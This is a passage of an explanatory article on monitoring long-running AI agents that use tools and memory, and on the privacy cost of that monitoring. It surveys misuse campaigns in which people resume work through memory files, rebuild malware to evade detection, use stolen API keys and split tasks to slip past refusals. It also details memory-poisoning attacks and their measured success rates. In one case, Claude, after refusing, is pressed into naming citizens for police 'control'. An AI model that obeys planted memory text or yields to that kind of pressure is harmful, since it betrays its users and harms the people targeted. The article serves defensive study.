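# Monitoring AI agents that use tools and remember, and what it costs in privacy

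## What is an AI agent with tools and memory, and who can watch what it does?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. A chatbot can only reply with text, but an agent can also edit files, run programs, open a mailbox or click through a website, because the software around the model gives it tools. Engineers call each of these actions a tool call. Much of this work is programming, and two widely used coding agents are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI.

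Agents now work for hours and sometimes days, and they keep notes that they reread the next time they start. This makes them more useful to everybody, including people who want to do harm, who can now spread a harmful project over many small steps that each look innocent. The company that runs the model, known as the provider, is more likely to notice such a project if it reads many requests together. To do that, it has to keep the requests, which are full of other people's code, mail and passwords. Better detection therefore reduces privacy, and by how much depends a good deal on what the agent and the provider send each other.

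### The loop, on one bug

Suppose an engineer at a small software company needs to fix a bug that logs customers out of the company's mobile app whenever they change their password. On Monday morning she opens a coding agent on her laptop and types a sentence asking for a fix.

The program on the laptop builds a prompt, the text the model will read. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the prompt in Codex as containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder and, last, the engineer's sentence. The program sends the prompt to the provider's servers, where the model produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command that runs the company's tests. If it is a tool call, the program on the laptop runs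 the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model reads the longer prompt and produces the next tool call.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for fixing failing tests: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Fixing the password bug would follow much the same sequence, perhaps over dozens of rounds. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, and the program then waits for the engineer.

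The model never acts on the laptop directly, even when an agent operates a whole desktop with mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes an arrangement in which the model returns an instruction such as "left-click at these coordinates", and the customer's own application performs the click, takes a screenshot and sends it back. The provider therefore learns about the machine only through software that the customer runs.

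### Where the memory sits

The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. It appears to remember within a session (one continuous run of an agent, from start to close) because the customer's software resends the entire history with every request. Bolin concedes that the total data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. If every round adds a page, the hundredth request is a hundred pages long, and by then the software has sent 5,050 pages in total. OpenAI offers an alternative in which its servers store the earlier exchange and the software refers to it instead of resending it. Codex doesn't use this option, mainly so that each request is self-contained and the product can serve customers who do not want their data stored.

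Because of resending, a late request in a session contains nearly everything that came before it. Someone monitoring the agent could learn most of what happened from that one request if sessions were short and agents worked alone, but this is often not the case.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls will reach that limit. Claude Code and Codex both handle this by compaction, which replaces the history with something shorter. Claude Code writes a summary that keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. Codex substitutes a short list that includes an encrypted item, which represents the earlier conversation but can't be read by the customer. So by Monday afternoon, the requests leaving the engineer's laptop may no longer contain the commands the agent ran that morning.

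Agents also delegate tasks to sub-agents, such as finding every place in the code that deals with logins. A sub-agent normally starts with an empty history, makes its own tool calls, and returns only a summary of its work to the main agent. Anthropic has an experimental feature called agent teams, in which several independent sessions share a task list and message one another.

An agent's work can also be split between providers. Fakti.bg's *Claude distributed a task to 161 OpenAI sessions* relays a user's account from October 2026. He says he asked Claude Code to recreate a 63-second video, and it found Codex on the same computer and planned to divide about 700 frames among 161 Codex sessions. He published the plan but no full log of what ran, so I would not rely on the number, but anyone with both products installed could set up something similar. In a job like that, Anthropic's servers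 handle the plan and OpenAI's handle the frames.

When the engineer opens a new session on Tuesday, Monday's history is gone from the prompt. She can reopen the old session, since Claude Code saves a transcript on her laptop. Otherwise, only what a person or the agent wrote down carries over. Notes, files or stored memories that an agent reads again in later sessions are called persistent context, and Claude Code has two main forms of it. The user writes standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md. The agent saves things it has learned, such as the user's preferences, in MEMORY.md, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first, load at the start of every session. Tuesday's session might open with a note that the login tests fail unless a certain database is running, so the engineer does not have to explain it again.

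Persistent context can also be stored elsewhere. In OpenAI's internal system for handling ChatGPT slowdowns, an alert creates a ticket. One agent looks for the cause, records its findings in the ticket and drafts a fix, which an engineer reviews. Once the fix is live, a second agent opens the same ticket, which holds the memory of the investigation, and checks whether the slowdown has gone. The system tracked more than 1,700 investigations in just over three months. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts other firms' software, has published an experimental version of the Codex loop in which its platform stores the conversation, files and tool results so that the agent can recover after an interruption. OpenAI has also been testing a mode in which Codex sets itself follow-up tasks across sessions and keeps going until the user puts it to sleep, according to a Wired report summarised in Slashdot's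 *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026). It had not released the mode at the time of the report, in late August.

### How long agents work unaided

Most published figures measure the size of a task by how long it would take a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, on their own, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share was 35%.

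Evidence on how long agents run is limited. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an executive at Monks, an advertising and technology agency, describes coding agents that worked for 36 to 48 hours with nobody watching, though he has an obvious interest in sounding ahead of the field. Ordinary use was very different last winter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds, and that only about one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes at the January peak. Multi-day runs are rare, but they are the hardest to follow.

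### Who can see what

Back to the engineer's bug. Several parties stand around the loop, and by default each of them sees a different part of it.

| Party | In the example | What it can see by default |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that runs the model | Every request and answer that reaches its servers, with whatever file contents, command output or screenshots they carry |
| Cloud reseller | A cloud company that sells access to the provider's model, if the employer buys that way | The requests that pass through its service; how much the provider also sees depends on the terms between them |
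| Customer | The engineer's employer | Whatever its own systems log |
| Employee or end user | The engineer | The session on her screen and, in Claude Code, a plain-text transcript on her laptop |
| People in the data | Users of the app whose details turn up in a log file | Nothing |

The provider has the widest view, but it is patchy. In February 2026 Anthropic's researchers wrote that they could not reliably group separate requests to the company's API, the interface through which customers' own software reaches the model, into sessions, so they judged 998,481 tool calls from that traffic one at a time. They could link requests across sessions in Claude Code, because Anthropic makes it, and follow a piece of work from start to finish. A later Anthropic study drew on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

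In a loop built like Codex, each prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before, so an API provider could match up some of an agent's requests. The matching fails at every compaction, every sub-agent and every new session, and a long job has many of all three.

The provider also cannot see past the customer's software. When an agent on the API orders a financial trade, Anthropic cannot tell whether the trade went through or was simulated, and its researchers believe that many of the data thefts they found in the traffic were tests. Similarly, an agent that seems to run unsupervised may have a person checking its work at a later step.

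The engineer has the fullest record of what the agent does, but does not necessarily read it. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions behind them let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they had not stopped paying attention. Anthropic has since changed the default setting. In recent versions of Claude Code, an automated classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the user no longer has to approve each step.

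How much the employer can see falls somewhere in between and depends largely on what it has set up. Digiday's executive says that his agency's clients ask to see what people prompted and what the models reasoned, and that a handful want a registry of every agent with an off switch. Presumably they ask because they do not get these things by default. A customer can also use the software kit from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* to build the loop into its own product, and the end user then sees only the agent activity that the product displays.

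The people whose data an agent handles are easy to overlook. Anthropic tells customers who build on its desktop tool to inform end users of the risks and get their consent. But a man whose support ticket is open on the screen is not an end user, and nobody asks for his consent, though his details may now be stored on a server he doesn't know about.

### Checks, records and what monitoring is for

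Seeing a request is one thing and keeping it another. Retention means that a provider keeps prompts and outputs for a set period after it has answered the request. Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?* gave the company's default for business customers as of March 2026: it deleted screenshots within 30 days unless the customer had agreed other terms, and kept them until then to help enforce its usage policy. Under zero data retention, or ZDR, a contract term for business customers, the provider discards prompts and outputs once it has processed the request. (Anthropic's later decision to require thirty days of records started a dispute over this term.)

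An agent can still run for two days under zero data retention (ZDR), because the customer stores the history anyway. In Codex, OpenAI sends the model's reasoning from earlier steps to the customer's machine in encrypted form. The machine sends it back with the next request, and OpenAI decrypts it. For a ZDR customer, OpenAI stores the decryption key but none of the data.

Under ZDR, a provider can still run per-request checks, which are automated safety judgements on a single request and its answer. Anthropic's desktop tool has a check with a similarly narrow view. Classifiers scan what the tools send back, including screenshots, for text planted to redirect the agent. If they find a likely case, they steer the model to confirm that the instruction came from the user before acting on it. Customers can ask Anthropic to turn this off. Cross-session monitoring is the automated analysis of many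 requests together, over time and sometimes across several accounts. It needs data from earlier requests, but strict ZDR does not keep their prompts and outputs.

People monitor agents to catch users who put them to harmful use, and to catch agents that act against their own users. An agent may act against its user because an outsider has hijacked it with planted instructions, or it may do so without outside interference. The focus here is mainly on misuse by people and on hijacking. Agents that turn against their users on their own are a large, separate subject, closely tied to how companies train and test models.

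Which records are useful depends on whether the engineer is the victim or the one doing harm. If her agent obeys a planted instruction, she is the victim and will gladly hand over the transcript on her laptop, which is good evidence. If she is the one doing harm, she can delete the transcript, the notes and everything else on the laptop. Her employer may have logs, unless she works for herself or the employer is involved. Beyond those, the only copies she can't delete are the ones that the provider or the reseller chose to keep.

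## What misuse becomes possible when an agent acts for days and remembers?

Much of what outsiders know about the misuse of long-running agents comes from providers' records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, is the largest collection of cases. It covers about forty operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Many were hacking campaigns, and others involved propaganda, state surveillance, weapons software and a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic gives each group a number beginning with GTG, for Generative Threat Group.

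Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they "aren't typical misuse". They are good evidence of what determined people have managed to do with agents, but not of how many people do it.

A campaign can depend heavily on an agent's tools, its long running time or its memory, and hardly at all on the other two, so it helps to ask which one mattered in each case.

### Campaigns that resume

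Memory mattered most in GTG-10007, an espionage operation that Anthropic traced to Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. They targeted roughly fifty organisations, from schools and shops to government agencies in several countries.

Between sessions, the group saved files containing its target lists, stolen passwords and other credentials, the state of each intrusion, and standing instructions for the agents. A new session read these files and continued the campaign. Technically, this is no different from the engineer's note that her login tests need a certain database running.

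Within a session, a lead agent split the work of surveying targets and moving through breached networks among many sub-agents working at once. The group also ran several projects in parallel with shared tools. One project searched continuously for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. Another mapped the systems of foreign governments and saved each round's findings to its memory, which added targets for the next round.

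Thirteen more agents collected documents on a fixed schedule, whether or not an operator was at a keyboard. The material was all public, and included military doctrine, contract postings, defence news and social media profiles. Programs that download web pages on a schedule are decades old. The newer step was using a model to summarise and score the documents in the style of an intelligence report, which used to take a team of analysts. The operators carried out hands-on break-ins only against victims inside China and left foreign targets to the automated workflows.

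Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group found similar files on an attacker's server that was open to the internet. The server held instruction files, a knowledge file and a folder named "memory". Soon afterwards it became a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

Files like these help an attacker resume work after a ban. They are stored on the attacker's own machines, so closing the account does not delete them, and the first session on a new account can read them. Bans often don't last. After Anthropic shut down a platform that resold Claude to virus researchers in countries it does not serve, the operator returned within days.

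But the files also put the whole operation in one place for anyone who gets hold of them. Amazon's CJ Moses reported that from 3 October to 5 November 2026, some of the company's decoy servers received requests containing the operating memory of attackers' agents. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework meant for testing a system's defences. The decoys imitated services that pass requests on to AI models, and since an agent's requests carry its history, the agents that used the decoys sent Amazon their own records. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the records included hundreds of targets, a fixed order of countries to work through and a rule against touching mainland China. Amazon cautioned that a name in the records did not prove a breach.

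### Agents that rebuild their own tools

Security products recognise malware partly by its traces. Once a defender identifies a new piece and publishes what it looks like, products everywhere can block it, and its makers have to do skilled work to produce another. This is one of the few ways defenders can make attacks take more work.

GTG-20006 handed that work to agents. Anthropic says the group matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, with a particular interest in drone makers. Its agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware. When one had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it passed the check, then set it up for use. Scheduled jobs also renewed stolen logins and copied victims' cloud files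 with no person involved. The human operators stepped in mainly to revise the agents' written instructions.

Anthropic concludes that such a group can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders write them, but it publishes no rebuild times or failure rates that would settle the point. In July 2026, Microsoft described how the group delivered malware through hotel wifi, which supports part of the case. The evidence for the rebuilding comes from Anthropic's records.

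The long running time clearly mattered in this case, but other thefts were quick. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, went from one stolen developer login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Google's investigators found a campaign that collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. A campaign that lasts for months is often a series of break-ins like these, each taking a weekend or less.

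### Running on somebody else's key

A company that builds on a provider's model identifies itself with an API key, a secret string of characters that its software sends with every request. The provider checks the key, answers the request and bills the account, but a valid key looks the same whoever sends it.

IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* credits the security firm Sysdig with coining the term "LLMjacking" for the theft of these keys in May 2024, when thieves mostly wanted free use of a model. Two of Anthropic's cases show how a stolen key can be used in a longer campaign.

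The ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) took AI keys from companies they broke into, and used one key for about three weeks. On that victim's account, they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. One affiliate also kept building his online shop for stolen payment cards.

GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacker with political motives, attacked European parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacker ran the campaign for a month entirely on keys that their owners had left exposed in public software packages. A relay program spread the requests across several keys, mixing them with the owners' own traffic. The hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including party donor and member records. Some of the data went into a dark web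 search engine where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

The more obvious gain for a thief is computing power. An agent resends its growing history with every request, so running many agents for days is expensive, and a thief who uses a stolen key leaves the victim to pay. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on break-ins investigated by Google and its incident-response unit, Mandiant, in which the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day and sometimes reached $1 million. In one, a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left a bill of nearly $1 million. That is almost two dollars a call, far more than a short chat message costs, which suggests long prompts like those agents send.

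The key also hides whoever is using it. The provider's records list the requests under the owner's name, in an account with a payment history and an ordinary reason to use AI. If a monitor flags them, the provider will first suspect an innocent company, and cutting off the account may take that company's products offline. If the owner's programmers send several thousand coding requests a day, a few hundred more from a stranger, also about code, would be hard to pick out by volume or topic.

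These two gains conflict because heavy use gets noticed. A service called Jet Night resells stolen access for about $60 a month, and it has announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled their keys. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that a thief who avoids extreme volumes "might fly under the radar". The three-week and one-month campaigns probably lasted that long because the attackers were fairly restrained or nobody was checking the bills.

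Resale of stolen access makes the records even harder to interpret. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam) describes a case from May 2026 in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes through one company's account. The security firm CrowdStrike thought that many of them came from the intruder's customers. The requests under one key may therefore come from its owner, a thief and the thief's paying clients, while one attacker may spread requests over a dozen keys. An investigator who treats each account as one person will confuse different people in the first case and fail to connect the attacker's accounts in the second.

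Some groups now use stolen API keys to steal more. In the largest campaign in Amazon's ARTEX records, agents searched for exposed AI applications, took their keys, checked that they worked and added them to a pool that paid for further searching. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking agent that criminals can buy and run on stolen keys with a budget cap. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight, which spotted the advertisement, could not verify the number.

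GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system and got the company's production keys. The next section explains this kind of attack. He switched his own work over to those keys, then tried much the same attack on about thirty AI companies in four days. He wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but he never got it. Anthropic says that in all these cases the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not get into its own systems.

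### Fake dates, propaganda and police work

The same features appear in cases without hacking. A Chinese app studio (GTG-15001) built more than twenty dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, in about 2.36 million messages. The studio paid real people to handle video calls, and its software tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. Each conversation taken alone looked like the ordinary role-play that many legitimate companion apps offer, and the deception was in how the studio ran the business.

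That operation persisted by running day and night and kept its memory in a normal database. Written memory played a larger role in GTG-84002, which Anthropic ties with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Hundreds of sessions began with the same doctrine file, which set the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood. The human operator used these sessions to manage about 300 fake influencer accounts, compile files on European lawmakers and ghost-write testimony meant for the UN Human Rights Council.

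A network (GTG-84006) aligned with the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK used one shared agent platform, whose memory files listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. The agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then chatted as him with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realize they weren't talking to him. Because the instructions were in shared files, the people producing the content did not need to coordinate or even know one another, so a monitor that looks for communication between people would have found little.

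The surveillance cases look more like routine office work. A Chinese municipal police unit, part of the cluster Anthropic calls GTG-14021, used Claude Code to gather posts, query a government database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. In a related case, Claude refused to write one such report, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as people to be "controlled". In Mali, one subscriber, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards (GTG-50027). This was a long software project directed by a person, so it didn't require an agent to run unattended. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access, but the platform kept working because it runs on the service's own computers with its own models.

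Other providers have had similar cases. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* covers two operations that OpenAI shut down in October 2026. Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently thought it was genuine. An Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets over fifteen months. ChatGPT supplied text for both operations, while staff, bylines and a plausible institution kept them going. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that Google found a contractor building a platform for more than 100,000 accounts, with agents running thousands of fake personas.

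OpenAI also noticed the Russian operators asking for help finding incidents they had no part in but could take credit for. Attackers write reports for bosses and customers, and have reasons to exaggerate. Investigators who recover an operation's own files, as Amazon did and Anthropic often does, have to allow for that exaggeration.

### What changed after November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known earlier case. The company detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Reveals it Detected and Stymied a Recent Cyber Breach* reports that the group had roughly thirty targets and breached a few. The agent carried out much of the hacking, at times performing several operations a second, according to a summary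 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. It also wrote notes good enough for one operator to hand over to another. The agent's tendency to make things up hindered the operation.

Anthropic reports that over the following year, the way of working it saw in a state campaign reached every class of attacker it investigates. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) likewise describes criminals using Claude Code as a lasting tool in campaigns of several weeks. But criminals were already using Claude Code in attacks before the espionage case became public. In August 2025, Anthropic reported on one who used it in an extortion scheme that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month.

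Compared with those two cases, the main changes are in upkeep and reuse. Where there were once handover notes, agents now use files to run a campaign over many sessions, sometimes for several people at once. Agents also maintain the tools they use. Anyone can download frameworks, such as ARTEX or PentAGI, of a kind that used to take a skilled team to build. Attackers now also seek access to AI as a goal in itself.

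Autonomy has also grown during 2026, though headlines overstate it. In September, Google said it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous series of attacks on real targets. In November, it reported a system that studied newly released security fixes, worked out which flaw each one repaired, and wrote and launched attacks with no person involved (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). That system automated the break-in, but not necessarily the rest of an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated attacks with no human involvement at all within three to six months, which implies that they had not yet arrived.

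### How new is it?

The techniques are mostly old. Anthropic writes that none of the hacking operations depended on a wholly novel one. The attackers used stolen passwords, outdated equipment and deceptive emails, all of which were familiar ten years ago. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still go for known, unfixed weaknesses, only faster and in more places. Some of the flaws were new, though of familiar kinds. The Changsha group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the hacktivist used an undocumented one in WordPress, the website software.

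In a campaign described in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, AI gave a Russian-speaking criminal with little skill more reach without making him a better hacker. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, he got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries by exploiting weak passwords and control panels that their owners had left open to the internet. When he met better defences, he gave up and tried somewhere else, Moses told CRN for *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*.

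Anthropic groups its cases by type of harm, but grouping them by how the parts of the work are connected is more useful to someone who has to find them in a provider's records.

| Pattern | How the work hangs together | Examples | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed campaign | Saved files carry targets, credentials and instructions into each new session | GTG-10007, GTG-84002 | Memory |
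| Repair loop | Agents test the attackers' tools and rebuild them after detection | GTG-20006 | Duration |
| Mass parallel work | Many agents do the same job on many victims at once | ShinyHunters affiliates, GTG-50020 | Tools |
| Borrowed account | The work runs on a stolen key, under the owner's name | GTG-50014, GTG-50029 | Access alone; a chatbot would do |
| Divided project | Someone splits a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces | GTG-87001, GTG-30006 | A plan kept outside the model |
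| Standing deception | One hidden purpose lies behind thousands of ordinary conversations | GTG-15001 | Duration |

The cases often combine several patterns. The hacktivist borrowed accounts and also ran sub-agents in parallel.

Misuse that splits a harmful project into separate tasks requires the least from an agent. A cell in northern Yemen (GTG-87001) that was developing guided rockets and missiles gave several Claude instances separate roles, such as writing code and reviewing it, and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session showed the whole purpose. An Iranian malware developer (GTG-30006) worked through free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but did worse when he broke the work into small web-development jobs. In both cases, a person could have kept track of the overall plan without relying on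 an agent's memory.

If the AI has no tools, an attacker has to copy commands back and forth, which limits how many victims he can handle. But tools don't determine how severe the harm is, and several of the worst compromises in Anthropic's report came from operations in which a human directed every step.

An agent that can work for days reduces the labour an attacker needs for each victim. Anthropic argues that if an attack takes less labour and the possible gain stays the same, targets that were not worth the trouble become worth it. That would lead to more attacks on small organisations, and the firewall campaign seems to fit this pattern. But Google finds that attackers using these frameworks currently give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces.

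Memory adds the fewest new kinds of misuse, since spies and criminals have always kept notes, but it changes who can use the notes. An agent can act on them in its first minute, under any account, whereas a colleague who inherited a human team's notes had to read and understand them first.

People still made the decisions that mattered most to them, choosing the targets, reviewing what the agents brought back and working out how to profit from it. Even the ARTEX agents, which ran for a month, followed their operators' instructions on what order to target countries in and which to avoid. This helps a monitor because the same human choices recur across sessions that otherwise have little in common.

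### How common it is

Anthropic gives no total that would show how often long campaigns happen. The closest evidence is Anthropic's separate study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its main conclusion was that the most dangerous actors now stand out by how well they coordinate AI, rather than by technical skill. But the count includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, for one type of misuse in one year. It doesn't show how many Anthropic missed, or how many of the 832 ran anything that lasted for days.

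A company that sells AI and argues for keeping records also has an interest in which cases it publishes, so evidence from outside the providers is valuable. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a network equipment maker, collected the prompt logs that coding agents leave on the machines where they run. It found attackers using the agents to write malware and scale up criminal campaigns. Its sample leans towards careless attackers, since it depends on those who left their logs where others could find them.

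The real number could be much higher than any provider sees. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes uses more than one AI model, so each provider may see only a fragment. Some attackers avoid providers altogether by running open-weight models, which anyone can download, so no AI company has a log of their sessions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a group with suspected links to China appears to have installed such models inside cloud systems it had broken into.

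Some activity that looks like an attack is legitimate. Many of the people in the Talos logs were looking for software flaws to report for a reward, and their sessions can look much like an attacker's. But collecting such rewards is weak evidence that someone is honest. One of the ShinyHunters attackers claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he was also extorting.

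## How do outsiders plant instructions in an agent's memory, and how are they found?

The Russian-speaking criminal who took an AI company's production keys got them by prompt injection. In this attack, someone puts instructions in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads them obeys them as if its user had written them. It works because tool results go into the same prompt as the user's request, and the model can fail to tell them apart.

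An ordinary injection ends with the session, but in memory poisoning the planted text enters the agent's persistent context and affects later sessions, after its source is gone. Suppose the engineer's agent reads a public bug report that says her team always sends its test logs to a certain address. If the agent saves that as a project note, it will load the note at the start of Tuesday's session, along with the genuine note about the database.

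### A biography with a hidden instruction

One well-documented case is an attack demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it to Microsoft in the autumn of 2025, and *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the steps.

The attacker shares a biography of Albert Einstein with an instruction buried in the middle. The user asks Copilot for a summary and gets a normal-looking one, which ends by asking whether the information was helpful. When the user replies yes or no, Copilot follows the buried instruction and saves a false memory that the user likes to see passwords and codes in a preview page. From then on, whenever the user pastes a password into any conversation, Copilot opens such a page, and loading it sends the password to the attacker's server.

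Making Copilot wait for the user's reply helps the attacker, because some safeguards look for a sign that the user wanted an action, and the reply can look like one. Once the memory exists, the passwords would still leak even if the user deleted the biography file.

Microsoft reported the memory flaw fixed in December 2025 and the leak through previews fixed on 5 March 2026. Rehberger describes no real victims, but an employer would have struggled to find any because, according to Microsoft's documentation as late as April 2026, memory actions left no entries in its audit log. Rehberger also showed that planted text could make Copilot delete memories, so an attacker could have removed the evidence.

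### Attempts on real users

Marketers have tried to plant instructions in the memory of real users' assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation. They were typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft examined the links and not the assistants' memories, so its count includes attempts that may have failed. It says the effect of the prompts varied between assistants and over time.

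Others have attacked the memory files directly. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. In a campaign documented by the security firm Snyk, malicious add-ons poisoned agents' memory files. In a demonstration by Cisco, a malicious software package altered Claude Code's MEMORY.md. The package wrote to the file itself, so Cisco did not have to fool the model. Anthropic has since closed that route.

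In tests of Claude Code and Codex, Gadgil and colleagues found that text already in a memory file could steer both the current session and later ones. Getting the agent to overwrite its own files through instructions in an outside document was much harder. That is reassuring, but they tried it only in early exploration and then concentrated on files that were already poisoned. Users can also add a poisoned file themselves, since many people copy ready-made CLAUDE.md files from public repositories.

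### How often it works

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the attack in three stages on six models. For the first stage, they built 700 test cases, each pairing an ordinary document, such as a news article or legal filing, with a false memory for the model to save. When the model wrote its own memories, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs, and 91.5% of those meant to change an agent's later actions. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 64.2% and 6.5%. Rates fell for every model when a separate program decided what to save.

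The researchers then opened a new conversation without the document. The software retrieved the false memory 90% to 98% of the time when the user's request was related to it, compared with 3% to 18% for unrelated requests. In related agent tasks, models given the memory acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. These results include Sonnet, which had rarely saved such memories itself, so the researchers placed them in its store for this part of the test.

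When all three stages were chained together and the request was related, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of conversation tests and 3% to 66% of agent tests. When the request was unrelated, it succeeded in no more than 5% of tests. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so the exact rates are dated.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed a single planted text for much longer. They built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some of them 60 sessions long, and ran them on five open-source memory systems. The attacker's only action was to plant the text in one tool result, normally in the first task session. With plain attack text, four of the systems stored it in some form in about 98% of runs. The agent then did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the system. When another model tuned the text to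 each system, the highest rate was 46%.

The planted text also spread. In the runs with plain text, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved it got at least some of it from entries the system had written or rewritten later. Deleting the original entry would have left those copies in place.

Real users' agents have fuller memories than a fresh test system, and this seems to protect them. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at most about 5% of later tasks, and on one system it never did. But on another, it still did so at least once in 45% of runs.

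### What a log has to record

Suppose a company learns that one of its passwords leaked through Copilot. An investigator has to trace the leak back to the biography, then find everything else the biography affected. Microsoft's design guidance recommends logging every memory operation in which an agent creates, reads, changes or deletes a memory, with the time, the identity behind the operation and the source. For Rehberger's demonstration, the log would hold the following.

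| What the log records | In the Copilot case | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| The write | A new memory about displaying passwords, with its time and wording | When the trouble began |
| Its source | The shared biography | Which file to look for in other people's accounts |
| Who or what made it | Copilot's memory tool, not the user editing her settings | Whether the user meant it |
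| Each read | Every later conversation that loaded the memory | Which conversations to examine |
| The action that followed | A preview page that contacted an outside server | Which passwords got out |

The hardest step is showing that a planted entry the agent read caused its action. In the runs with plain attack text, a retrieved entry led to the attacker's goal at most about a quarter of the time, so investigators can use a log of reads to list suspect sessions, but not to prove that the entry influenced the agent. They could test for influence by rerunning the task without the entry and checking whether the agent behaves differently.

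Products now cover part of this. Microsoft (2026) announced in June that Copilot records memory updates in an organisation's audit logs, where security staff can search them. It describes tracing a memory from its source document to its later influence as a goal. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the log in its service for hosted agents shows which agent and session a memory came from. An investigator may still have to read the session's record to find the web page or email responsible, and if nobody kept that record, the source could remain unknown.

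### Labels, expiry, separation and rollback

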